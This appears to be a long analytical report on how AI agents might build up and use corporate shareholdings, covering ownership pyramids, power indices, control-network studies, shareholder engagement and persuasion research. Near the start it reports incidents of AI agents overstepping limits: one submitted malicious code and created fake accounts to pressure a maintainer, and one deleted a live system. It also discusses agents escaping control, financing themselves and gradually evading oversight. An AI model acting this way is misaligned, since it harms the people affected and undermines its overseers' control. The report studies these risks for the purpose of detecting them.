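A similar incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute tested a model with some of its safeguards switched off. According to the institute's account, published that October, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, groups this with other incidents in which models acted against real systems without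 specific authorisation.

In both cases the agent put pressure on a person who could refuse it. Shareholders often do this to company managers, usually by lawful means. The incidents make it more plausible that an agent with a stake in a company would pressure a reluctant manager without being told to, and might do so dishonestly. They are not evidence that an agent would acquire a stake for that purpose.

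In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that people did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. That reassurance will weaken as models improve. It is also weaker for shareholdings than for catastrophes, because directing a portfolio that someone else has paid for takes much less capability than defeating human control.

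### The loop between wealth and capability

One worry is that an agent could finance its own improvement. It would spend its earnings on computing power, become more capable and then earn more. The extra computing power could let it run more copies of itself, reason for longer about each decision or even train a better model.

An agent can cover its own costs only if its earnings, after other expenses, exceed what it spends on computing. For its growth to speed up, additional computing must also bring in more than it costs. If an extra $100 of computing brings in only $80, the agent is better off not buying it, and the cycle of reinvestment stops.

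In the real trials, agents did not meet the first condition. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on running the models and earned no outside revenue. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' December trial took in $826 and lost $2,742, which implies spending of about $3,568. They therefore earned about 23 cents for every dollar they spent, excluding computing costs. Agents have met part of the condition only in simulation, and Vending-Bench 2 scores also exclude the cost of running the model.

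Agents have already bought services to get around their limits, which is a small part of the loop of earning money and spending it to become more capable. The Qwen agent, for example, paid for a second email service when the first stopped sending its messages. But an agent that rents a commercial model can pay only for longer reasoning or more copies of that model, and must wait for the developer's next release for the model itself to improve. AI companies run a version of the whole loop by selling access to models and using the money to buy chips and train better ones, but people still make the main decisions and the companies own the results.

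*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) studies how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate beyond human control. One of its two scenarios is an agent that escapes from where it was running and acquires resources by itself. The paper concludes that current systems have not fully demonstrated the necessary abilities, though the gap is closing rapidly, and that there are no confirmed real-world cases.

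If the loop did start, an agent would probably not buy shares first. An agent that could turn $100 of computing into $150 of earnings would have little reason to buy shares that return 7% a year. It might buy them once it had more money than it could usefully spend on computing, or earlier if a stake gave it influence over a supplier of chips or electricity. Finding no suspicious shareholdings would therefore be weak evidence that no loop was under way.

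### Is ownership a likely route to power?

An AI system that sought power would have good reasons to ignore the stock market. Shares cost a lot, and shareholders usually have to wait for a meeting to use their influence. Brokers ask who their customers are, large holders have to report their stakes, and shareholders have to go through human directors to affect a company's operations. A judge can also freeze shares or cancel votes, and the legal owner can dismiss the agent at any time, whereas a copy of a model running on someone else's computer may be very hard to recall. The agents that broke rules in 2026 targeted accounts, code and computer systems. This is only weak evidence that a power-seeking system would ignore shares, because the known incidents arose in tasks that had nothing to do with them.

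These obstacles mainly hinder an agent that acts against its owner's wishes. If the owner has asked the agent to invest, the owner supplies the money and can pass the broker's checks, and there is no unauthorized purchase for a court to reverse. Training models to be honest and obey the law also does little to prevent a buildup of holdings. A model that refuses to enter a false date of birth would still buy shares for a client, and should. Shares that an agent chose this year still carry votes next year, even if a newer model has taken over the portfolio.

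People already seem willing to delegate to AI systems. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that outsiders could join a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own AI businesses. Slashdot reports that customers can hand a company over to agents with access to email, telephone and banking. The use of AI in shareholder voting and Delaware's draft law on AI-managed companies also suggest this willingness. This evidence does not show that people will hand over large stakes without review, because the businesses in the trials were small experiments.

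Review may weaken over time, however. Bollinger and colleagues concluded from interviews with 14 experts that as agents prove useful, people check their work less and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This is expert opinion, and nobody has measured the effect for investment. But current systems already have the abilities needed for the paper's other scenario, in which an agent with a legitimate job goes beyond what its operators intended. In the paper's example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent given a routine repair task in December 2025 deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

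An outage gets attention within minutes, but an agent that slowly builds up stakes in a client's suppliers might cause no visible harm for years, and a client who earns good returns has little reason to investigate. People can reverse a shareholding, but only if someone notices a problem and wants to act.

An agent that has escaped control and needs resources quickly is therefore unlikely to choose ownership. An agent is more likely to build up ownership stakes when people supply the capital and stop paying attention. How likely depends on how much money they give it and how closely they review what it does with that money, which the business trials did not measure.

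## How much control does a chain of partial stakes give?

A chain of partial stakes can give the person at the top a majority of a company's votes but only a small share of its profits. An AI agent could therefore use the money people entrust to it to control companies far larger than any it could buy outright. The arithmetic is the same whoever makes the decisions, but the evidence on how investors use such chains comes entirely from human investors, ordinary companies and governments.

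### Pyramids

Suppose a person owns 51% of company A, A owns 51% of B, and B owns 51% of C. This is an ownership pyramid, a chain in which each company controls the next. If C pays out $100 million in profits, B gets $51 million. If B and A pass on everything they receive, A gets $26 million and the person gets $13.3 million. The person's cash-flow rights in C (the share of its profits that reaches them through the chain) are therefore 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%.

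The person's control rights in C (the share of votes they can command) are still 51%, even though other investors are entitled to 87% of the profits. With 51% of A, the person can elect A's board, which decides how A votes its shares in B. A can therefore elect B's board, which decides how B votes its 51% of C. Two more companies in the chain would cut the person's share of the profits to 3.5%, but the person would still command 51% of the votes in the last company.

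This gap gives the person at the top a reason to move money up the chain. If C overpays A by $1 for some service, the person gains 51 cents through A and loses 13 cents through C. An AI agent told to maximise the person's returns would find such deals profitable even if it had no goal of its own. C's other investors could sue its directors for favouring one holder, but only if they noticed the overpayment.

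A common way to measure control through a chain is the weakest-link rule, which takes the smallest stake in the chain as the owner's control rights. In a chain of 60%, 25% and 70%, the rule gives 25%, while the cash-flow rights are 10.5%. The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the other shareholders, so it gives 25% no matter who owns the other 75% of the middle company. If one rival owns that 75%, the person at the top has no say in the company at the bottom. If thousands of small investors own it, the person may control the whole chain.

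La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1999), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, measured how common pyramids are. They traced who ultimately controlled the 20 largest listed firms in each of 27 rich economies, mostly with data from 1995 and 1996. They counted a firm as having an ultimate owner if someone held more than 20% of its votes, directly or through a chain in which every link was above 20%. Of the firms, 36% had no ultimate owner, families controlled 30% and governments controlled 18%. Among firms with an ultimate owner, 26% were in pyramids. That share was 18% in countries whose laws protect small shareholders well and 31% in the others.

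These figures are old, and they leave out many chains. La Porta and colleagues counted a chain as a pyramid only if it had at least one listed company between the owner and the firm. The 26% therefore excludes chains that run only through private shell companies, where outsiders would find it hardest to see an AI agent's role.

The choice of cut-off also matters. Peter Munk, the founder and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, had 79.7% of the votes in a holding company called Horsham but only 7.3% of its capital, because some of Horsham's shares carried extra votes. Horsham owned 16.3% of Barrick, so Munk was entitled to only about 1.2% of Barrick's profits through this chain. Munk controlled Barrick under a 10% cut-off, but the company had no controlling owner under a 20% cut-off. La Porta and colleagues thought Munk's control was evident either way.

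Samsung Electronics was a harder case because Lee Kun-Hee, whom La Porta and colleagues describe as its founder, held votes both directly and through other companies. Lee held 8.3% of the votes directly. Lee also had 15% of an insurer that held 8.7%, and 14.1% of another company that held 3.2%. No single chain reached 20%, so Samsung Electronics counted as having no controlling owner. If Lee could direct both companies, however, Lee controlled 20.2% of the votes. Software that checks chains one at a time would miss a position like this.

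### When a minority of votes is enough

A holder with less than half the votes can often win because small shareholders rarely act together. Power indices are meant to measure this advantage. The best known, the Shapley-Shubik index, is based on a model in which shareholders join the supporters of a proposal one by one, in random order. The pivotal shareholder is the one whose votes take the total past half. A shareholder's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that shareholder is pivotal.

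Power in this sense can differ greatly from the number of shares held. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023) gives the example of a company whose three shareholders own 45%, 45% and 10%. Any two of them form a majority and none can win alone, so all three have the same index, one third.

Large listed companies usually have far more shareholders than this. John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley's *Values of Large Games II* (1978) covers companies with a few large holders and an "ocean" of infinitely many tiny ones. Suppose one holder has 20% of the votes and the ocean has 80%. The large holder joins at a random moment and is pivotal if ocean holders with between 30% and 50% of all votes have already joined. That range covers 20 of the ocean's 80 percentage points, so the large holder's index is 25%. In general, a single large holder with a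 fraction *w* of the votes, where *w* is less than one half, has an index of *w*/(1 − *w*).

This assumes that everyone votes. If only half of the ocean votes, the ocean casts 40 points and the large holder casts 20, so a majority is 30. The holder is then pivotal if between 10 and 30 of the ocean's 40 points have joined before it, which gives an index of 50%.

| Stake of the large holder | Index if all other shares vote | Index if half of them vote |
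|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 66.7% | 100% |

Low turnout helps a large holder more than a modest purchase of extra shares would. For example, if index funds with 40% of a company abstain or use mirror voting, a 10% holder's power index rises from 11% to 20%.

Companies where this matters are common. Aminadav and Papaioannou (2016), in *Corporate Control around the World*, used the Shapley-Shubik index to trace control of more than 40,000 listed firms in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012. In 2012, more than 53% of listed firms had no shareholder holding more than 20% of the votes, according to a summary of their work in Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki's *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (2020).

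### What a power index assumes

The Shapley-Shubik index leaves out shareholders' preferences and treats every order of joining as equally likely. For the ocean of small holders, this amounts to assuming that every level of support from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The Banzhaf index instead treats each shareholder's vote as a coin flip. If very many tiny holders have 80% of the votes between them, about 40 points go each way, and a holder of the other 20% decides almost every vote. That holder's Banzhaf index is then close to 100%, compared with 25% on the Shapley-Shubik index.

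Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, tested the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices on a large sample of British companies. Power is hard to observe, so Leech compared the indices with case studies and expert opinion about when a large shareholder controls a company. The Banzhaf index matched this evidence much better, and Leech concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index was unsuitable for measuring shareholders' power. One likely reason, which James Coleman raised as an objection in 1971, is that the Shapley-Shubik index comes from a theory of bargaining in which the winners divide a prize. Most votes instead decide whether an organisation will do something, such as merge, and the result affects losers as well as winners.

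The 25% figure is therefore probably too low for a holder who faces a truly disorganised crowd. But small shareholders often follow management's advice, and then neither index is a good guide. A large holder's power to oppose management depends heavily on how loyal the small shareholders are to management, which neither formula includes. If 80% of the ocean's votes go to management, management has 64% of all votes and its opponents, including the 20% holder, have 36%. If only 60% of the ocean's votes go to management, it loses by 48% to 52%.

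AI could also make small holders less independent. If many of them let the same AI tool decide their votes, they would vote like one large block and could outvote the 20% holder. If an AI agent directed three shell companies with 4% each, an index that treated them as separate players would understate the agent's power.

### Adding up ownership when companies own one another

Multiplying stakes down a chain works only if the chain ends. In circular ownership, money can pass round the loop repeatedly. Integrated ownership adds up all the direct and indirect routes by which profits reach an owner. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) credits Brioschi and colleagues (1989) with an early and rigorous version of this method.

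The method starts with a matrix, *W*, in which each entry is the fraction of one company that a particular owner holds directly. Multiplying *W* by itself gives ownership through one intermediary, multiplying by *W* again gives ownership through two, and so on. Adding the direct and indirect ownership together gives *W* + *W*² + *W*³ + …, which equals *W*(*I* − *W*)⁻¹. Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix version of division. The pyramid of three 51% stakes has only one route, so the formula gives the same 13% as before.

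Now suppose a person owns 20% of company A, company B owns the other 80% of A, and A owns all of B. Let *x* be the person's integrated ownership of A. The person has 20% directly. They also have an indirect claim through B, and because A owns all of B, their share of B is also *x*. This gives the equation:

*x* = 0.2 + 0.8*x*

The solution is *x* = 1, so the person is entitled to the whole economic value of A. This is correct because there is no other outside owner. When A pays out $100, the person gets $20 and B gets $80. B pays its $80 back to A, which can pay the person another $16, and so on until the person has received the full $100.

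The person does not control A, because they cast only 20% of its votes and B casts the other 80%. A's directors choose B's directors, who decide how B votes on A's directors. The people who already run the two companies can therefore keep themselves in office against the wishes of the only person with money in them. Delaware's corporation law prevents this by barring a company from voting its shares in a company that controls it. But that rule applies to corporations, so it would not obviously cover the pair of limited liability companies that Shawn Bayern proposed as a legal vehicle for autonomous software.

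In Bayern's pair, the two companies wholly own each other, so the equation becomes *x* = 0 + 1*x*, which is true for every value of *x*. In matrix terms, *I* − *W* has no inverse. The method cannot identify an owner because no profits leave the loop. If a person bought just 1% of A from B, the equation would become *x* = 0.01 + 0.99*x*, and the answer would be 100%.

An investigator who got no answer from this calculation would have good reason to ask for the original records, because ordinary groups of companies have outside owners somewhere. The failure would not prove that an AI system was in charge, because the equation would also fail if a database left out the person's 20% stake and recorded B as the only owner of A.

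### The network of global control

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, applied this kind of calculation to much of the world economy. They began with 43,060 transnational corporations in 2007 data from Orbis, a commercial database, and followed every recorded shareholding up to the owners and down to the subsidiaries. This gave a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with about a million ownership links.

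The researchers estimated control of each company in three ways. The main method assigned all control to any shareholder with more than 50% of the shares. The second divided control in proportion to shares, and the third gave extra weight to a shareholder much larger than the rest. They then added up the revenue of all the companies that each shareholder could influence, directly or through other companies.

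Loops made this difficult. The usual formula requires that no group of companies wholly owns itself. Vitali and colleagues say this condition always holds, but Bayern's pair would break it. Even when the condition holds, the formula exaggerates control. In a test network of six companies worth 1 each, it gave one company control over a value of 54, although the whole network was worth only 6. It also gave an outsider with a tiny stake in a loop control over everything in the loop, just as the 1% holder of A gets the whole value of A. This is correct for profits, but a tiny stake carries nowhere near that much voting power. Vitali and colleagues corrected both problems by removing the loops that led back to each company and handling the densely linked part of the network separately.

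They found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, held 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. The network had a core of 1,318 companies that all owned parts of one another, directly or indirectly, and about three quarters of them were financial firms. A group of 147 corporations in this core held nearly 40% of all control. The group's share stayed between 37% and 40% under all three ways of estimating control, so the concentration does not depend on which of the three is used.

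It is much less clear that the 147 companies control anything together. Many of the top holders were competing fund managers, which hold shares for many clients in separate funds. The 39th-largest holder was the Depository Trust Company, which keeps shares for banks and brokers and does not decide how to vote them. Vitali and colleagues acknowledged the debate about whether financial firms use their votes, and cited research in which Fidelity's funds voted against management on governance proposals 33% of the time, while 11 other fund groups averaged over 60%. This suggests funds do use their votes, but not as a bloc. The researchers also wrote that no study had shown or ruled out that the core ever acted together.

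The finding is therefore best read as a measure of how concentrated shareholdings are. It is also dated, since it describes 2007, and Lehman Brothers, 34th on the list, collapsed the following year. The objection about separate managers would weaken if many of them let the same AI system decide their votes. Ownership data could not reveal that change, because the recorded holder of every share would stay the same.

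### Newer network studies

Later researchers have tried to measure the control that holders gain by combining minority stakes. Suppose a shareholder owns 30% of a company and a majority of a second company, which owns another 25% of the first. The shareholder can direct 55% of the first company's votes. Mizuno and colleagues point out that the main method of Vitali and colleagues gives this shareholder no control of the first company, because neither stake in it is above 50%. In 2020, Mizuno and colleagues published their own measure, which repeatedly simulates the random-order vote of the Shapley-Shubik index in every company at once. Whoever wins control of a company in one round also votes its shares in other companies in the next. A shareholder's score is the fraction of rounds in which they end up in control.

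The researchers applied the new measure to 2016 data for 49 million companies. China's government ranked first, with expected control over companies with $7.4 trillion in revenue, followed by Norway's government with $2.6 trillion. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, ranked first when they counted only direct stakes, 882nd by the older method and 31,340th by the new one. It fell so far because the new measure assigns all control to the owners at the top of each chain, and BlackRock has shareholders of its own.

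In 2023 Mizuno and colleagues published a companion measure that also credits companies in the middle of a chain. Under that measure, BlackRock rose to third place on data from December 2020. An investigator looking for AI-directed stakes would need both measures, because an AI-run company with human shareholders is in the middle of a chain. A measure that credits only ultimate owners could give such a company almost no weight, even if the company decided every vote.

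Comparing the two measures also helps find circular ownership, because loops inflate the second far more than the first. The French banking group BPCE stood out because it controlled $0.39 trillion in revenue on the first measure and $2.5 trillion on the second. The cause was ordinary, since BPCE's subsidiary banks own shares in their parent. The fund manager Vanguard also has a lawful and nearly circular structure, because its own funds own it. Mizuno and colleagues conclude that this makes it independent of outside shareholders. However, people who invest in the funds still receive the profits, so Vanguard is very different from two companies that own only each other.

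Abeltino and colleagues describe a 2017 model that finds the cheapest set of share purchases that would give a buyer control of chosen companies, counting the votes of any company the buyer already controls. A regulator could use it to find important companies that a buyer could control with a small investment. The model assumes that share prices stay fixed during the purchases, and it ignores takeover rules and resistance from other owners, so gaining control would usually cost more in practice.

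Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI*, report a case in which a small stake appears to give a lot of control. They adapted the simulations of Mizuno and colleagues to single companies. An investment fund with about 3.4% of the shares in the Italian bank UniCredit had control in about 63.7% of the simulated rounds. But the fund is a private company that does not disclose its shareholders, so the tracing stopped there and the simulation attributed to the fund control that might belong to others. When the researchers traced control through intermediaries, most of it came from a second fund manager, in which the first was a large shareholder. The 63.7% is therefore partly a result of missing data, and does not mean that the fund gets its way in 64% of the bank's decisions.

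An AI-run company with undisclosed shareholders would get the same kind of exaggerated score. That could help detection by drawing attention to the company, but many ordinary private firms would get high scores for the same reason.

Missing data had an even larger effect for Enel, an Italian energy company in which the state owns about 23.6%. More than half of Enel's shares belong to investors not identified in the data. When Pannone and colleagues left those shares out, the state had complete control. When they divided the shares equally among the known private investors, the state lost control to them. Both assumptions are unrealistic, because the unknown shareholders still exist and don't all give their votes to a few large funds. A regulator could still run the calculation both ways for every important company, then start by identifying the missing shareholders of the companies where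 the result changes.

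## How do shareholders influence firms without a majority of votes?

Shareholders who own a small part of a company influence it mainly by talking to its managers in private. If that fails, they can sell their shares, vote against directors or campaign publicly for other shareholders' votes. The evidence that these methods work is about human investors. There are no known tests of how a company's board responds to an AI agent.

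### What investors do when they are unhappy with a company

Private talks leave few public traces, so researchers have to ask investors about them. McCahery, Sautner and Starks (2015), in *Behind the Scenes*, surveyed 143 people at institutional investors, organisations such as pension funds and asset managers that invest other people's money. The table shows the percentage who said they had used each method in the previous five years.

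| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Talked to management | 63% |
| Voted against management | 53% |
| Sold shares because of poor performance | 49% |
| Talked to directors without management present | 45% |
| Sold shares because of poor governance | 39% |
| Submitted a proposal for a shareholder vote | 16% |
| Took legal action | 15% |
| Criticised the company publicly | 13% |

Investors seem to try private methods first. Researcher Laura Starks explains in McCombs School of Business' *The Threat of Exit* that managers are much more willing to talk to investors who won't embarrass them in public. Institutional investors usually submit a shareholder proposal only when they can't reach an agreement with management.

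The 63% is probably too high for investors in general. Only about 4.3% of the people invited took part, and the researchers think their sample leans towards active, long-term investors. But it covers the largest institutions well. Thirty-four respondents worked for institutions that managed more than $100 billion, and only 128 such institutions existed at the time.

### The threat to sell

A shareholder can put pressure on managers just by being able to sell its shares. When a well-informed investor sells a large stake, other investors may take it as a sign of trouble, and the share price falls. Managers often own shares too and would lose money, so they may change course to keep the investor. If they do, the sale never happens, and trading records don't show the investor's influence.

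In a survey of investors by McCahery and colleagues, 42% believed that the threat of selling shares changes what managers do. Of those, more than two thirds thought an investor needed a stake of at least 2% for the threat to work, while 20% said the size did not matter. A very large stake can weaken the threat, because selling it would push the price down before the investor had finished. These are investors' opinions of their own influence, and the researchers did not ask the managers.

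When asked what makes the threat of selling effective, 72% of respondents rated other investors selling for the same reason as important. 78% also said they sometimes or often approach management before they sell. Index funds, however, can't easily sell one company's shares because they aim to match a whole market, so they have to rely on talking and voting.

### How often do companies give way?

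TIAA-CREF, which manages pensions for American teachers and academics, gave researchers its letters to 45 companies it had contacted about governance between 1992 and 1996. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) found that the fund reached an agreement with the company more than 95% of the time. In more than 70% of cases, it did so without a shareholder vote. The researchers independently verified that at least 87% of the companies took steps to comply.

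A shareholder who has submitted a proposal can privately agree to withdraw it in return for a promise from the company, and the other shareholders then never vote on it. Haan's *Shareholder Proposal Settlements and the Private Ordering of Public Elections* describes how such deals have led companies to publish what they spend on influencing elections. Those deals had a public result, but if a company instead agreed to change a supplier or drop a project, outsiders might see the change and have no reason to connect it with a shareholder.

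The British fund manager Hermes gave researchers access to its records. Becht and colleagues (2009) report in *Returns to Shareholder Activism* that Hermes's UK Focus Fund worked mostly through private interventions, which a study based on public information would have missed.

A much larger study found a much lower success rate. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined how one institution pressed 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The institution was among the world's 100 largest by assets, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2015), and used letters, votes, emails, telephone calls and meetings. Karakaş (2015), in *Active Ownership*, reports that 18% of the institution's 2,152 attempts succeeded, counting each series of contacts about one issue as one attempt. The rate was 24% for governance and 13% for environmental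 and social issues. Successful attempts took almost a year and a half on average.

The gap between 95% and 18% probably reflects what the investors asked for. TIAA-CREF contacted few companies and raised only governance issues. The other institution made many more requests, including environmental ones that could be expensive to meet. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often shareholder requests succeed in general.

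Investors may also choose to approach companies that are ready to yield. Karakaş reports that the institution was more likely to contact companies with a reputation to protect, and that these companies were also more likely to agree. Suppose a shareholder asks a company to appoint another independent director when the company already plans to do so. The company agrees, and the shareholder counts the appointment as a success even though it would have happened anyway.

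The same problem affects the evidence on share prices. In the year after the first contact, shares in companies that agreed to the investors' requests returned 7.1 percentage points more than shares in companies of similar size, while those that refused showed no unusual returns. The changes may have been valuable. But companies that were already recovering may also have been more willing to cooperate, and their shares would have risen without any letter. Contacting companies at random could separate the two explanations, but these investors chose which companies to contact.

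Support from other investors seems to help shareholders influence firms. Karakaş found that collaboration raised the chance of success, especially on environmental and social issues. In slides on a later study of coordinated engagement, Dimson (2025) reports that investors succeeded more often when one led and others supported it. That study was still under review at a journal.

### How Engine No. 1 won three seats at ExxonMobil

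The best-known case of a tiny shareholder defeating a large company is that of Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil's shares. In December 2020, within a week of its launch, the firm announced that it would propose four candidates for Exxon's 12-seat board. Three of them won seats in May 2021, despite opposition from Exxon's management.

In a proxy fight, a shareholder asks other shareholders to elect its own candidates to the board. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021) describes how Engine No. 1 ran one at Exxon. CalSTRS, the second-largest American pension fund, owned more than $300 million of Exxon stock and endorsed Engine No. 1's candidates on the day the campaign began. Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, then held more than 100 meetings with institutional investors. His case was largely financial. Exxon had lost half its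 market value since 2010 while its net debt rose from $8 billion to $63 billion, and none of its independent directors had experience in the oil and gas industry.

Many shareholders were already unhappy with Exxon. BlackRock had voted against some of its directors the year before, and in 2017 both BlackRock and Vanguard had supported a proposal that Exxon disclose its climate risks. Engine No. 1 gave shareholders other candidates to vote for.

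The three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, held about 21% of Exxon's shares between them. Because only 72% of all shares voted, they had close to 30% of the votes cast. The table combines the certified results in ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021) with the managers' choices, which come from Ball, Miller and Westcott (2021), in *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*

| Engine No. 1's candidate | Votes (millions) | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Elected |
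|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | 1,511 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gregory Goff | 1,426 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | 1,218 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anders Runevad | 295 | No | No | No | No |

At least two of the three index managers supported each successful candidate. Several large pension funds supported Runevad, but none of the three managers did, and Runevad finished last by a wide margin. The managers' refusal can't explain all of that gap, because the two main proxy advisers did not recommend Runevad either.

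BlackRock alone could have reversed the result. Karsner beat the Exxon candidate who came closest to winning by 73 million votes, and BlackRock reported holding 283 million shares. If BlackRock had voted all of those shares for Exxon's candidates, Hietala would have fallen to about 1,228 million votes. Each of Exxon's four candidates for the contested seats would have had at least 1,380 million, and all three challengers would have lost.

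They would also have lost if the three index managers had abstained, as American regulators' guidance of December 2026 allows index funds to do. Hietala would have had about 620 million votes, compared with almost 1,100 million for the weakest of Exxon's candidates. Abstention would therefore have helped Exxon's management, which individual investors usually support. Those investors held 47% of the shares according to Ball and colleagues, or 40% according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021).

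A challenger can't count on support from index managers. *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2022) argues that the Big Three managers have incentives to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer too much to the companies' managers. According to Van Wert, BlackRock and Vanguard supported fewer than 5% of shareholder proposals on environmental, social and governance issues from 2015 to 2019. Skadden also notes that 0.02% was an unusually low stake for a successful proxy fight. The case shows that a small holder can win, but it is famous because it was an exception.

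### Why the size of a stake is a poor guide

Engine No. 1 owned 0.02% of Exxon, far below the 5% at which owners of listed American companies must report their holdings. A power index, which counts only the votes a shareholder holds, would have given it almost no power. An investigator who ranked Exxon's shareholders by size would have missed the one that changed a quarter of the board. Large stakes can also overstate a shareholder's influence, since an index fund manager with 8% of the votes may vote with management for years.

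Engine No. 1 was easy to notice anyway because it had to campaign in public. An AI agent that ran a proxy fight would also have to reveal itself or its owner, at least to the shareholders whose votes it wanted. Private requests are much harder to find. If TIAA-CREF's experience is typical, most modest governance requests succeed before there is a vote to examine.

Companies and investors hold the records of their contact with each other. A company's files may include letters, emails and notes of meetings, and a regulator with the power to demand them could check whether apparently unrelated shareholders made the same request to many companies. If they did, the regulator would have reason to investigate whether one party is directing them, though separate investors may also make the same request because they copied a public campaign or used the same AI model to write their letters.

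Even a complete file would not show how much influence the shareholder had. Investors tend to approach companies that are ready to change, so a letter followed by a change is weak evidence that the letter caused it. Internal documents from before the letter arrived would be more useful. If they show that the board had rejected the idea, the shareholder probably had some effect.

### What would differ for an AI agent?

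An AI agent could make engagement worthwhile for much smaller shareholders. When McCahery and colleagues asked investors why they did not engage more often, the main reasons were too little to gain, stakes that were too small, too few staff and too many companies in their portfolios. A shareholder who pays for a campaign also shares the benefits with every other shareholder, including those who did nothing.

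Suppose an investor owns 0.1% of a company worth $10 billion, and a policy change would raise the company's value by 1%. The investor would gain $100,000. If an attempt to change the policy has an 18% chance of success, the expected gain is $18,000, which would not pay an analyst for many months. If an AI agent could do the work for $1,000, it would be worth trying, and probably also at every other company in which the investor owns shares. But if thousands of investors did this, managers would receive far more letters than they could read, and would start to ignore them or have AI systems answer them.

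Agents could also strengthen the threat to sell. Investors say the threat works best when others sell for the same reason, and agents built on the same model might well reach the same conclusion on the same day. Managers who knew this would have to worry about many small stakes as if they were one large stake, even if the agents never communicated.

It is less clear whether an agent could win an argument with a board. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people's views by 8.3 points more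 than a neutral conversation did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

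The researchers did not test directors or managers, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect on them. A board can take weeks over a decision and pay lawyers and analysts to check each claim, so a flood of doubtful facts should persuade it much less. Directors also deal with investors they have known for years, whereas the participants talked to strangers about matters in which they had little or no stake. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that face-to-face meetings might favour humans.

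The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading would matter little if the conversations took place just before a shareholder vote, but more in a campaign that takes a year and a half. An agent could keep writing to shareholders throughout that time, though nobody knows whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect.

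Individual shareholders resemble the participants in these experiments much more than directors do. They are members of the public, many own too little to study a proposal in detail, and few campaigns can afford to talk to them one at a time. At Exxon they held between 40% and 47% of the shares, and 73 million votes decided the last seat. An agent that could hold hundreds of thousands of conversations might therefore gain more from canvassing small shareholders than from arguing with the board. Canvassing would also be easier to detect, since any of those shareholders could publish the messages.

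An agent can't persuade directors or managers who won't meet with it. According to Van Wert, Exxon did not let shareholders meet its independent directors before 2021. Engine No. 1 gained credibility from the support of a large pension fund, and an agent working openly for such a fund would have the same advantage. An agent acting through an unknown shell company would have to build trust from scratch. It might also skip private talks. The AI agent that shamed a software maintainer for rejecting its code went straight to public criticism, which only 13% of the surveyed investors had used and which tends to make managers less willing to talk.

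## Do firms with the same owners behave differently?

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in competing firms. Shareholders who press a company usually want it to earn more, but common owners may want it to compete less, because some of its gains come at the expense of their other holdings. Economists have tested for more than a decade whether common ownership raises prices, and they still disagree.

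An AI agent that built up stakes across an industry would be a common owner, so this research is the best available guide to the effects those stakes might have. All the evidence on shareholdings is about human investors. The experiments with AI systems are about pricing and trading, and none of those systems owned shares in competing firms.

### Why a common owner might want less competition

Suppose airlines A and B each sell 100 tickets on a route and earn $50 on each ticket. If A cuts its price by $10, it wins 40 of B's passengers. A's profit rises from $5,000 to $5,600, because it now earns $40 on each of 140 tickets. B's profit falls from $5,000 to $3,000. Shareholders who own only A want the price cut, but a shareholder with equal stakes in both airlines doesn't, because the two airlines together earn $1,400 less.

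In the standard theory, A's manager serves all of A's shareholders by maximising A's profit plus κ (the Greek letter kappa) times B's profit. If κ is 0, the manager cares only about A and cuts the price. If κ is more than 0.3, B's loss of $2,000 outweighs A's gain of $600, and the manager leaves the price alone. The weight depends on who owns the two firms:

κ = Σ*cb* / Σ*ca*

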